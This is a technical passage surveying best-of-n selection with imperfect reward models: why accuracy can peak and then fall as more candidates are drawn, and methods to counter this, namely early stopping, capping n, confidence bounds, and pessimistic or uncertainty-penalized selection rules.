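A peak can also occur when the two groups have equal variances but the errors are heavy-tailed. For Student's t error with ν degrees of freedom and scale σ, larger errors become relatively more likely explanations of a high score once they exceed σ√ν. Gui and colleagues use the chance of such an error to estimate the best n at about 4, 11 and 26 for ν = 1, 3 and 5. Exact calculation for answers that are right half the time gives 5, 11 and 22 to 24. Tripling σ lowers the peak but barely changes the best n. A developer who attributed the decline after the peak to unequal variances would use the wrong quantities to estimate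 the best n.

### Stopping early without labels

When a system is answering a new prompt, nobody has labelled its candidates, so the means and variances of the two groups are unknown. Yano and colleagues estimate them from the scores alone. After each new candidate, their rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the component with the higher mean as the correct responses and the other as the incorrect ones. Sampling stops at the first n that meets three conditions:

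- n is at least 32;
- the lower component has the larger standard deviation;
- the n* calculated from the fitted components is no larger than n.

The rule then returns the highest-scoring response drawn so far. It requires at least 32 draws because the theory of maxima is inaccurate for small samples, so it cannot prevent accuracy from declining before then. In the normal version of the RAMO example, accuracy falls from 61% to 49% by n = 32.

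The labels on the components can be wrong. If incorrect responses have both the higher mean and the larger spread, the upper component is wide and the rule never stops, so it does no worse than ordinary best-of-n. If incorrect responses have the higher mean but correct ones have the larger spread, accuracy would recover at large n, but the rule stops before then. This second case occurred in only 1.39% of problem instances. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point reduces that to 0.40% and keeps about four fifths of the instances in which stopping could help.

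Those percentages come from the true groups, but the fitted components may not correspond to correct and incorrect responses. Fitting two normal distributions to a single left-skewed one will tend to produce a narrow upper component and a wide lower one. That pattern triggers a stop, and it could occur even on a problem where every response is correct. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that scores without two clear peaks need further study. The effect of the one-point requirement also depends on the reward model's scale, since the gap between the group means on GSM8K was 1.3 points for RB2 and 3.9 for Skywork Qwen 8B.

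The table shows accuracy without and with the stopping rule. The planned n is the number of candidates drawn if the rule never stops.

| Reward model | Planned n | Candidates saved | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, declining problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 1,024 | 23.6% | 36.1% → 35.8% | 15.1% → 15.6% |
| | 8,192 | 27.6% | 37.3% → 37.3% | 3.7% → 7.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 1,024 | 17.5% | 36.5% → 36.4% | 25.6% → 26.0% |
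| | 8,192 | 21.0% | 37.5% → 37.6% | 17.9% → 20.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 1,024 | 23.9% | 37.9% → 37.5% | 15.3% → 15.6% |
| | 8,192 | 27.9% | 39.5% → 39.4% | 4.9% → 8.6% |
| RB2 | 1,024 | 27.8% | 33.7% → 33.7% | 16.4% → 17.7% |
| | 8,192 | 32.0% | 34.3% → 35.0% | 5.7% → 11.6% |

Across all problems, the rule draws a fifth to a third fewer candidates with almost no loss of accuracy. But a developer could save as many by planning a smaller n for every problem. Interpolating between the published values gives the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n at the same average number of candidates. At a planned n of 1,024, the rule's accuracy is within about 0.2 points of that figure, above or below. At 8,192, the rule is ahead by 0.1 to 0.2 points with the Skywork models and by 0.8 with RB2. Most of the saving therefore comes from the diminishing returns of drawing more candidates. Only the RB2 result suggests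 that the rule is good at picking which problems to cut short.

Yano and colleagues compared their rule with five variants of a stopping rule by Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), using the same average number of candidates for each method. At 32 candidates, all six methods were within 0.2 points of each other. At 1,024, the new rule reached 33.9%, while the best of the five variants reached 32.2%. The comparison did not include ordinary best-of-n.

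The gains on the declining problems are larger but harder to interpret, because Yano and colleagues do not state how they chose those problems. If they chose them because accuracy had fallen by the end of the curve, almost any rule that stops early would appear to help, even one that stops at random. Stopping at n = 1,024 would have raised accuracy on these problems much more than the stopping rule did, for example to 15.3% instead of 8.6% with Skywork Qwen 8B. A convincing test would pick the declining problems using one half of each pool and measure the gain on the other half.

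### Choosing a cap from labelled pools

With labels, a developer can measure the whole best-of-n curve. Rank the K responses in a pool from the lowest score to the highest. The response at rank j wins a random draw of n if the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 responses below it, so

P(rank j wins) = C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a pool of four with n = 2, the probabilities from the bottom rank upwards are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Multiplying each probability by the response's true reward and adding up gives the expected result for every n up to K, without any simulation.

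If the calibration curve has a single peak, the developer can stop at the first n where adding another candidate doesn't help. Gui and colleagues prove that this n is the best overall. Raising n by one multiplies the weight on each quantile u by u, which shifts weight towards the high quantiles, where the curve falls, so once extra candidates stop helping, they never help again. If the curve has more than one peak, this rule can stop too soon, as it would in the earlier example where a tenth of answers got a three-point bonus.

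Choosing n and evaluating it on the same labels would exaggerate the benefit. Gui and colleagues therefore split the prompts for each of their 65 combinations of task and reward model in half. On one half, they checked whether the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average. If it was, they capped n at whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 gave the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They measured the result on the other half, then swapped the halves.

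Across all 65 combinations, the cap gained 0.85 points of accuracy over best-of-32 (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). In the six combinations where the top eighth was worse than average, it gained a mean of 9.2 points, which accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. Four of those six did best at n = 1, where the cap meant not using the reward model, and these four contributed over 80% of the gain.

Gui and colleagues compared the cap with soft selection. Soft selection scores all 32 candidates, then samples one with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the candidate's score quantile. Setting λ to zero gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives best-of-32. With λ tuned on the same labelled half, soft selection gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points in the six failing combinations. The cap's advantage of 0.17 points overall is within the margin of error, but the cap takes less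 compute because it needs fewer candidates.

Only nine of the 130 halves had a cap with a clearly positive gain on the other half, eight on the coding task MBPP+ and one on GPQA. The top-eighth statistic predicted these nine well, with an average precision of 0.83, compared with 0.07 for random guessing. (Average precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds.) Ordinary rank accuracy scored 0.75, and the interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.22, includes zero. Unlike rank accuracy, though, the labelled curve indicates where to put the cap.

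The best n can be hard to estimate even with many labels. For Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500, the exact best n was 68 with the question included, but estimates from smoothed versions of the same data ranged from 6 to 45. Without the question, accuracy fell steeply and every estimate was 3 or 4. The estimate is least stable when accuracy barely changes with n, which is also when a poor choice of n loses the least accuracy.

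### HedgeTune

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues proposed HedgeTune in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which tunes the strength of selection on a validation set with known true rewards. HedgeTune converts scores to ranks within each prompt and uses a root finder to locate the peak of true reward. Gui and colleagues credit the same paper with the integral that expresses V(n) through the calibration curve.

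For best-of-n, treating n as a continuous number shows what the root finder has to solve. Differentiating the integral for V(n) gives

dV/dn = ∫ Q(u) (1/n + ln u) n u^(n−1) du

The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, so the bracket averages zero. The integral is therefore the covariance, among winners, between true reward and the log of the score quantile, and it is zero at the peak. If winners from higher quantiles tend to have higher true reward, n should go up, and if they tend to have lower true reward, it should come down.

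As an example, let Q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. True reward rises with the score up to about the 95th percentile and then collapses to zero at the very top. The integral gives

V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100)

and the derivative is zero at n = 10, where the expected true reward is 0.82. At n = 100 it is 0.49, the same as for a single random response. In this example the rule of thumb n = u/(1 − u) would suggest about 21, so solving for the peak is worth the trouble when the labels are available.

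*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that HedgeTune requires a true reward for every sampled candidate and does not estimate the uncertainty of its answer. Both are drawbacks when people supply the labels, because the validation set may then be small, and an apparent peak in reward on a small set can be only noise.

### Choosing n by a lower confidence bound

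Schweisthal and colleagues need only one true reward per prompt. Their method suits a company that has logged one response to each user's request, along with the user's feedback, and can draw more samples from the same language model.

A logged response with score quantile u is n u^(n−1) times as likely to win best-of-n as to be a single random draw. Weighting each logged reward by that factor therefore estimates V(n). To find the quantile, the method draws M extra responses to the prompt and scores them, with no labels needed. If L of them score below the logged response and none is identical to it, the unbiased estimate of the weight is

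n × C(L, n − 1) / C(M, n − 1)

The method also uses a model that predicts true reward. The estimate for each prompt is the average predicted reward of the best-of-n winner, plus the weight times the difference between the logged reward and the model's prediction. This second term corrects bias in the predictions, so the estimate remains valid even when they are poor. Better predictions make the estimate more precise.

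The weights make large values of n expensive to evaluate. Their mean square is n²/(2n − 1), so N labelled prompts carry about as much information as N(2n − 1)/n² labelled winners. With 1,000 prompts, answers that are right half the time and a prediction model that explains nothing, the precision is roughly as follows:

| n | Equivalent number of labelled winners | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
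| 4 | 438 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 121 | 4.5 |
| 64 | 31 | 9.0 |

Picking the n with the highest estimate would therefore often mean picking a large n whose estimate was high by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues offer this rule as one option. Their second option picks the n with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single response, and returns a single response if no bound is above zero. The bounds hold for all the tested values of n at once, so the bound for the chosen n is still valid.

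Suppose the estimated improvements at n = 4, 16 and 64 are 8, 12 and 15 points, with margins of 5, 10 and 20. The lower bounds are then 3, 2 and −5, so the cautious rule picks n = 4, even though the estimate is highest at n = 64. With enough data, the rule will, with high probability, do no worse than a single response. But it can still miss a better n, and with few labels it will usually choose a small one.

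A plot from the same paper shows why the score can't replace the labels. It covers three language models, with 512 responses to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems. As n increased, the average score of the selected response kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

### What each rule requires

| Rule | True rewards needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (Yano and colleagues) | None | Assumes two normal groups and cannot stop before n = 32 |
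| Held-out cap (Gui and colleagues) | Every response in each pool | Applies to one task, reward model and mix of generators |
| HedgeTune | Every sampled candidate | No estimate of uncertainty |
| Lower confidence bound (Schweisthal and colleagues) | One per prompt | Imprecise at large n |

The choice between the last three should depend on the cost of the labels. Unit tests can label 32 programs per prompt with little more compute than it takes to generate them, and a full pool then gives the whole curve directly. Human judgements are expensive enough that needing only one per prompt is an advantage. Only the label-free rule can adapt n to an individual new prompt, but the evidence that it picks the right prompts is weak.

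### Why a rising curve guarantees nothing at larger n

A pool of responses cannot rule out a decline at a much larger n. Gui and colleagues show how a tiny change to a reward model can cause one. They start with a reward model whose errors are normal with constant variance, so more candidates always help. They then give each response a small probability π of receiving a heavy-tailed error instead, regardless of its quality. The two reward models select the same response unless at least one of the n candidates gets such an error, which happens with probability at most nπ.

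If the probability π that a candidate has a heavy-tailed error is one in 100,000, these errors change accuracy at n = 256 by at most 0.26 percentage points, which no realistic experiment would detect. At n = 1,000,000, about ten candidates have such an error, and one of them is likely to score highest if the errors are large enough. As n grows further, the benefit of selection disappears.

More prompts would narrow the uncertainty at the values of n already tested, but would not extend the range of n. A confidence bound has the same limit, since with M extra responses the weights are defined only up to n = M + 1. Gui and colleagues suggest examining how quickly incorrect responses become rarer as the score rises, which indicates whether the tail is heavy. This check can reveal a common problem, but a sample of a few thousand responses is too small to reveal one that affects one response in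 100,000.

Staying within the tested range sacrifices little accuracy. On the problems that Yano and colleagues studied, going from 1,024 to 8,192 candidates took eight times the computation and raised overall accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.5 points, depending on the reward model.

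## Selection rules that penalize uncertainty

Capping n limits the harm from unreliable scores by reducing the number of candidates. A developer who knows which scores are unreliable could instead keep all the candidates and change the selection rule. The usual method, pessimistic selection, subtracts a penalty from each score based on its estimated uncertainty and returns the response with the highest adjusted score. In a simple case, theory gives the best penalty.

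### Shrinkage when the error variances are known

Let the true reward R of responses to one prompt be normal with mean 0 and variance t². Candidate i has its own normal error with a known variance σi² that is unrelated to its true reward. The shrinkage formula from the constant-variance model then applies to each candidate separately:

E[Ri | Si] = Si × t² / (t² + σi²)

Choosing the candidate with the largest shrunken score gives the highest expected true reward of any rule that uses only the scores and variances. Shrinkage can change the order of the candidates only if their variances differ.

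Suppose t = 1, a noisy candidate scores 3 with σ = 2, and a precise candidate scores 1.5 with σ = 0.5. The noisy score shrinks to 0.6 and the precise one to 1.2, so the precise candidate is the better choice. Developers more often use a linear penalty, S − kσ, which picks the noisy candidate whenever k is below 1. Raising k above 1 corrects this choice but makes others wrong. A candidate that scores 1 with σ = 1 has a shrunken score of 0.5, and one that scores 0.3 with σ = 0.1 has a shrunken score of about 0.3, yet the penalty picks the second whenever k is above 0.78, so no single k gives the right choice for both pairs.

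Shrinkage subtracts S × σ²/(t² + σ²), which is proportional to the score, while the linear penalty subtracts kσ whatever the score. Below the mean, shrinkage therefore raises scores and the penalty lowers them. If the noisy candidate scores −3 and the precise one −1.5, shrinkage gives −0.6 and −1.2 and ranks the noisy candidate higher, because its low score is probably due to noise. The penalty ranks the precise candidate higher for every positive k.

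Shrinking scores towards a prior mean favours the noisiest candidate when every candidate scores below that mean. This rarely happens if the mean is the average for the prompt, but it may happen on a hard prompt if the mean is the average for *all* prompts. Estimating the mean from the candidates' own scores is safer.

The next table gives the winner's expected true reward when half the candidates have σ = 0.5, half have σ = 2, and t = 1.

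| Rule | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Highest S − σ | 0.66 | 1.30 |
| Highest S − 2σ | 0.61 | 1.73 |
| Highest shrunken score | 0.72 | 1.85 |

The stronger penalty is worse than the weaker one at n = 4 but much better at n = 64. Winning scores rise with n, and the overestimates rise with them, so a value of k tuned at one n may not suit another.

The linear penalty has a worst-case justification. Suppose each candidate's score S is within a known margin w of its true reward, where w can differ between candidates. The response with the highest S − w has a true reward of at least its own S − w, and therefore at least the S − w of the best candidate. The best candidate's S − w is at most 2w below its true reward, so the worst-case loss depends only on how uncertain the best candidate's score is. For ordinary best-of-n, it also depends on the uncertainty of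 the winning response's score, which could be the least reliable of all.

The argument requires the margins for all candidates to hold at once. For normal errors, 95% confidence requires a margin of 1.96σ for one candidate and about 3.4σ for 64. A bound meant for a single response can fail badly after selection. With t = 1 and σ = 2, about one response in 270 scores above 6. At a score of 6, the usual one-sided 95% lower bound on the true reward is 2.7, but the expected true reward is 1.2 and the bound has about a 5% chance of holding.

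### When the variance is informative or wrong

If the error variance depends on true reward, the variance is evidence of quality. In an extreme case, wrong answers have σ = 1 and right answers have σ = 0.5, so a developer who knew each σ could pick out the right answers without looking at the scores. More commonly, noisy responses would be somewhat better or worse on average than precise ones, and each score should then shrink towards the mean for responses with that variance. If noisy responses are on average more than 0.75 better than precise ones, the noisy candidate in the earlier example becomes the better choice, and penalizing it would be a mistake. If noisy responses are worse on average, shrinking all scores towards a common mean penalizes them too little.

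Gui and colleagues proved a drift towards the noisiest level of true reward. A rule that cannot observe σ for individual responses can detect this drift only from the calibration curve, which requires labels to estimate.

Errors in estimating σ also change the choice. If a developer underestimates both standard deviations by half, the noisy candidate's score shrinks to 1.5 and the precise one's to 1.41, so the noisy candidate wins. Random errors in the estimates also affect selection, because a noisy response is more likely to win if its σ is underestimated. With five ensemble members and normal errors, the estimated standard deviation is less than 0.42 times the true one about 5% of the time. Among 64 equally noisy candidates, about three would have estimates that low.

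### Ensemble minimum and variance penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of pessimistic selection for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They adapted the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained five smaller reward models on the same 46,000 comparisons with different random seeds. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

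They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The minimum works roughly like a linear penalty. If the members' errors are independent and normal with equal variance, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. When the variance is small, the variance penalty is closer to shrinkage, which then subtracts about Sσ²/t². But the variance penalty can lower a score without limit, while shrinkage never moves it past the prior mean. The right λ also depends on the units, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance.

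Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. With reward models of 44 million parameters and correct labels, all three ways of combining scores (the mean, the minimum, and the variance penalty) improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over the average result of using one member alone, and none over-optimized. Averaging alone may therefore account for most of that gain. With 25% of the labels reversed, the gains reached about 75%, and the mean over-optimized while the minimum and the variance penalty did not, which is the study's best evidence that penalizing disagreement helps. Most reasonable values of λ, the weight on the variance penalty, worked, and adding a fifth member to an ensemble of four made little difference.

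In reinforcement learning, the same penalties reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With noisy labels, disagreement between the ensemble members grew by about 150% when the policy was trained on their mean score, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalized policy had evidently moved towards responses on which the members agreed, which is an improvement only if they scored those responses accurately.

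Ensembles probably handle random label errors better than systematic ones, such as a general human preference for longer answers, because random errors contain no consistent pattern for all the members to learn. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles, the policies exploited errors that every member shared.

### A confidence bound that allows for unreliable annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate the uncertainty from the training data instead of from an ensemble. They assume that true reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, and that annotators differ in how reliably they prefer the better response:

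P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x) × (R(A) − R(B))))

Here x is a set of annotator characteristics, such as age or education, and g(x) is the annotator's reliability. An annotator with g = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative g tends to prefer the worse response. For two evenly matched responses, a comparison by an annotator with g = 0.5 gives a quarter as much information about the reward as one by an annotator with g = 1.

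The method estimates the reward weights and the reliability function by improving each in turn. It then selects the response with the highest lower bound:

S − q √(φᵀVφ / M)

M is the number of comparisons, V is a matrix that measures how poorly the data determine the weights in each direction, and q is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. V includes the extra uncertainty from estimating the annotators' reliability. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected loss relative to the best candidate falls in proportion to 1/√M, with a constant that depends on how well the data cover the *best* responses. In simulations where their model was correct, nominal 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true values 95% to 96% of the time. They also report improvements over ordinary best-of-n with real language models.

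This penalty is still linear and covers only the uncertainty caused by limited, noisy comparisons. Four times as much data halves the penalty but does not remove errors that arise because the features cannot represent what people value. In the regression example with 1,000 labels, the bound would subtract about 0.3 from the score of a response five standard deviations from the centre, but if the true relationship is the curved one in that example, the line overestimates that response by 4.8.

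### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n is milder than choosing the highest score. It resembles the rank-based soft selection that Gui and colleagues compared with a cap on n, but it returns each candidate with probability proportional to exp(S/τ). A very small temperature τ therefore gives ordinary best-of-n. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) note in *Best-of-Tails* that the same exponential weighting maximizes the average score minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the usual RLHF objective.

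Soft selection's weights do not depend on how uncertain each score is, so two responses with the same score are equally likely to be selected even if one score is less reliable. Soft selection only limits how much any high score counts, which lowers the expected true reward when high scores are reliable. In the constant-variance normal model, the expected true reward under soft selection approaches t²/τ as n grows. With both standard deviations equal to 1 and τ = 1, it never exceeds 1, whereas ordinary best-of-64 reaches 1.66.

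### Pessimism about rare responses

The algorithm of Huang and colleagues, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence. Let w be the probability of selecting a response divided by its probability under the reference policy. The aim is to maximize the average score of selected responses minus β/2 times the reference policy's average of (w − 1)². At the optimum, S − β(w − 1) has the same value for every response with a positive weight, so the weight must rise linearly with the score:

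w = max(0, (S − c)/β)

The cutoff c makes the average weight equal to 1.

The χ² penalty is pessimistic because it limits the damage from reward-model errors. If ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, the mean absolute error on selected responses is at most ε times the square root of the average of w². In effect, the algorithm treats a response as uncertain if selecting it would require raising its probability a lot, rather than estimating the error on each response.

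If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, and the weight rises from 0 at the cutoff to 10 at a score of 1. Responses with scores in the top 1% then make up about 10% of those selected, however many candidates the developer draws. With best-of-64 they make up 47%, and with best-of-1,000 nearly all.

For these scores, the χ² rule closely resembles a cap on n. Best-of-13 has almost the same average of w², and its average score is 0.929, compared with 0.933 for the χ² rule. The rules differ more when the scores are unevenly spread, because best-of-n uses only their order. The χ² rule chooses almost at random when all the candidates have nearly the same score, but strongly favours a few that score much higher than the rest.

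To apply the rule, the algorithm draws n responses and uses their scores to estimate c. It then draws a fresh set and accepts each response with probability w/M, where M is the largest possible weight. It returns the first response it accepts. In the example M is 10, so it accepts one response in ten on average, and the chance of accepting none of 64 is about 0.1%. If it accepts none, it returns one more random draw.

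Huang and colleagues prove that the regret relative to a better policy with coverage C is at most of the order of

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

Once n is large enough for the chosen β, this guarantee does not get worse as n grows. The best β is ε/√C. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and all constants set to one, the bound is 0.095, about half the best bound for ordinary best-of-n. Reaching it takes roughly 320 candidates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues prove that any method needs at least about 1/ε candidates to match the best possible rate. A developer who doesn't know C and ε still has to tune β.

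On GSM8K, with the OpenAssistant reward model and several reference policies, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic algorithm's accuracy levelled off. The guarantee still allows some decline, since accuracy can start above the guaranteed level and drop towards it.

The χ² rule can be much stricter than soft best-of-n in extreme cases. Suppose one response in a million scores 1 and all others score 0. With unlimited sampling, the exponential weights at τ = 0.1 select the rare response 2.2% of the time, while the χ² rule with β = 0.02 selects it about once in 20,000 times. Both settings have a largest weight of 10 when scores are uniformly distributed. The χ² rule is much safer if the high score is an error, but it almost never selects the rare response even if the score is correct.

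### Penalizing responses unlike typical ones

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the χ² rule is too conservative because it penalizes all rare responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their method, called caution, adjusts each score separately.

One selection rule uses a small network trained to reproduce one layer of the reward model's internal state on typical responses. The network should do this badly on responses unlike those it was trained on, so its squared prediction error serves as the measure of uncertainty. The rule subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. Training the network requires prompts and sampled responses but no labels, and checking a candidate takes about as much compute as scoring it.

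Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate the responses and the OpenAssistant reward model to score them. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K training problems, then tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
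|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined rule beat the score alone by 3.3 points when each was at its peak and by 9.6 points at n = 512. The 15.5% gain that Yu and colleagues highlight is relative and compares the combined rule's peak with the score's result at n = 512. The combined rule's result fell 1.5 points after its peak, although they describe the improvement with n as monotonic.

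On the other two datasets, ignoring the score worked best. All the rules return a random response at n = 1, so the accuracy of a single response on BigBench-Hard could not exceed 17.3%, the lowest of the three rules' peak accuracies. Choosing the response with the smallest prediction error from 512 candidates gave 22.1%. Unfamiliar responses were therefore more often wrong, and the penalty worked as a second measure of quality, which an adjustment for independent noise would not do.

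Formatting may explain part of the gains. Yu and colleagues show two responses to different problems. The reward model ranked the first response top of 1,000, although its answer was wrong and it lacked the required answer line. The combined rule ranked it 996th. The second response, which was correct and properly formatted, rose from 976th under the reward model to first under the combined rule. Yu and colleagues suggest that the method detected the missing format in the first response. If so, the gains may be smaller on tasks where good and bad responses look alike.

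Other tests also suggest that the prediction error is not a calibrated estimate of σ. When the score and penalty were rescaled to unit variance, accuracy at n = 512 was highest with four times as much weight on the penalty as on the score. Larger networks reproduced the reward model's internal state more accurately but selected worse responses, because they also predicted it well for unfamiliar responses. Accuracy at n = 512 fell from 81.0% to at most 74.9% when the networks predicted a random network's output instead of the reward model's internal state.

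Yu and colleagues also prove that the advantage of caution over best-of-n grows at least as fast as √(log n) if the true reward is linear and strong assumptions hold. The method can therefore work in principle, but a developer cannot easily check whether these conditions hold for a real reward model.

### Setting the degree of pessimism from the score tail

Hsu and colleagues' Best-of-Tails method chooses between soft and pessimistic selection for each prompt. It rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that the share of responses within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). The share scoring above 0.9 is then 10% if κ = 1, 56% if κ = 4, and 0.01% if κ = 0.25. Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" for a large κ, which means that many responses score near the maximum, whereas the term normally means that extreme values are unusually common.

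The choice between pessimism and exponential weights can be based on an upper bound on regret that balances the gain in score against exposure to the reward model's errors. When many responses score near the maximum, strong selection gains little and increases the exposure, which supports using pessimism. When high scores are rare, mild selection would hardly ever find them, which supports using exponential weights. The argument compares upper bounds and describes the reward model's error by a single average, so it doesn't establish which rule is better on a particular prompt.

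The method takes the K highest of the n scores, with K about √n, and estimates κ as the average of log((1 − next score)/(1 − S)), where "next score" is the one ranked K + 1. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

and returns a candidate with probability proportional to [1 + (α − 1)S/τ]^(1/(α − 1)). The constant κ₀ is usually the median κ over prompts. When α is close to 1 the weights are exponential, and when it is close to 2 they are linear.

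If the top five scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.90, the estimate of κ is 1.26, and with κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.93. If they are 0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, the estimate of κ is 0.04 and α is 1.27. Under exponential weights with τ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.8. At the same τ, the ratio is 1.4 when α = 1.27 and 1.1 when α = 1.93.

These weights do not exactly solve Hsu and colleagues' starting objective. Without a penalty, that objective is largest when the rule always returns the highest-scoring response, but at α = 2 the weights become proportional to the score as τ approaches zero. For uniform scores and a large pool, such weights are exactly as selective as best-of-2. The formula lacks the cutoff c that lets Huang and colleagues' algorithm ignore all but the highest scores. Hsu and colleagues' pessimistic baseline also omits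 c, which may be why its results stopped improving early.

The experiments tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU's mathematics and chemistry questions, and AlpacaFarm, where a reward model supplied the true reward. They covered several reference policies and four reward models, with n up to 1,024. In the plots, true reward eventually fell with ordinary and soft best-of-n. Best-of-Tails showed no similar decline and reached higher true reward than the pessimistic baseline. An intermediate α fixed for all prompts might have done the same, so comparing the two would show whether adapting α to each prompt matters.

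Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy when n is below about 50. If the assumed tail shape is right, the estimate's relative standard error is about 1/√K, which is 35% at n = 64 and 18% at n = 1,024. The estimate also depends on the assumed maximum score, although most reward models have no natural maximum. In the example with a crowded top, doubling the assumed maximum would lower κ from 1.26 to 0.06.

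### Does the spread of scores reveal which ones are wrong?

Gui and colleagues used the spread of the highest scores to predict where a smaller n would help. The AUC was 0.355, with a 95% interval from 0.133 to 0.589. The estimate is imprecise because only nine of the 130 cases benefited from a smaller n. The interval includes 0.5, which is chance level, so the result does not show that a wide spread is a sign of safety. It does make a strong positive relationship between spread and benefit unlikely in those data.

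They could not test Best-of-Tails because the public scores had no known maximum, so their result is only indirect evidence about it. They predicted failures for whole combinations of task and reward model, while Best-of-Tails adjusts its rule for each prompt. Each pool also had just 32 responses, so κ would have depended on about five scores per prompt.

The reason for the poor prediction does apply to Best-of-Tails, which also uses only the scores and has no information about which answers are right. Suppose two reward models give the same set of scores to a pool of answers, but one gives the top scores to right answers and the other to wrong answers. Any method that uses only the scores will choose the same α for both. Best-of-Tails can therefore detect harmful errors only if the shape of the tail is related to them in practice, which the results so far do not establish.

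### Responses that are unusual because they are good

All of these rules can reject an excellent response because its score is uncertain, and some of these rejections are unavoidable. In the example with t = 1, even under the best possible rule, a response with σ = 2 has to score above 6 to beat a precise one that scores 1.5. A response with a true reward of 3, better than about 99.9% of responses, scores that high only 7% of the time. Lowering the threshold would let through many more mediocre responses with lucky scores. Only better information about the response, such as a human check, would prevent these rejections.

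Pessimistic rules lose more than this when they subtract too much or treat unfamiliar responses as wrong. On a hard problem where most attempts make the same mistake, the correct solution is the unusual one. Caution can penalize that solution because its network learns from the reference policy's typical responses, whether right or wrong. Yu and colleagues reply that Caution penalizes only responses that look unfamiliar in the reward model's own features, so an ordinary solution in rare wording need not receive a large penalty. This does not protect a correct solution that uses an unfamiliar method.

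An ensemble penalty does not lower an unusual response's score if the members agree on that score. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum can be too conservative, but the variance penalty lets a developer adjust its weight, λ. The confidence bound of Liu and colleagues is weakest when the comparisons contain few responses like the best ones, and collecting more comparisons with such responses would strengthen it.

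Huang and colleagues instead reply that their lower bound makes some loss from poor coverage inevitable. But that bound applies to the worst case, in which the reward model's errors fall on exactly the responses that matter. If a reward model scores rare, excellent responses accurately, ordinary best-of-n will find them more often than any of the pessimistic rules.
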